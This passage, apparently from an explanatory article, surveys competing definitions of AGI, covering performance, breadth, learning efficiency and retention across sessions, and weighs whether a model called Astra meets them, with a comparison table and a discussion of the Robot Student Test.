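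The AGI Society makes the same complaint about Brockman. The Next Web disagrees, saying he used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That description doesn't specify which humans, or what the systems must be smarter at. The society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed, and concluded that none is generally accepted. For some tests, including Turing's imitation game, the society's evidence came from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence.

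Researchers who do give a definition also reach opposite conclusions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language let them do an open-ended range of things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would be trained on far less text than today's models and would learn and reason much better.

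| What would count as AGI | What it mainly measures | Whether a model that retains nothing could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | Performance | Hardly, since the work would take more than one session |
| Being generally smarter than humans (OpenAI) | Performance | Yes, if evaluators judge each task separately |
| Eight of ten varied tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Performance, with some rapid learning | Possibly, if each task fits within one session |
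| Doing an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Breadth | Yes |
| Learning more from much less data (Bach) | Learning efficiency | Possibly, if it learned quickly enough |

The verdicts in the last column are inferences from the definitions, not claims by the people named. They show that a definition based on performance can still require retention, because some achievements take longer than one session. Bach's standard, like Chollet's, is about learning but doesn't require a system to retain what it learns.

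Astra's scores on unfamiliar games count in its favour under the video-game task, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Mastering a game within hours would not show that Astra could still play it a week later. The Robot Student Test, a proposal that the AGI Society cites, would require a machine to take university courses and earn a degree as people do. A model that already knew the material could pass the exams without learning anything. To test learning, the university would have to teach it something new in the first term and examine it on that material in the last.
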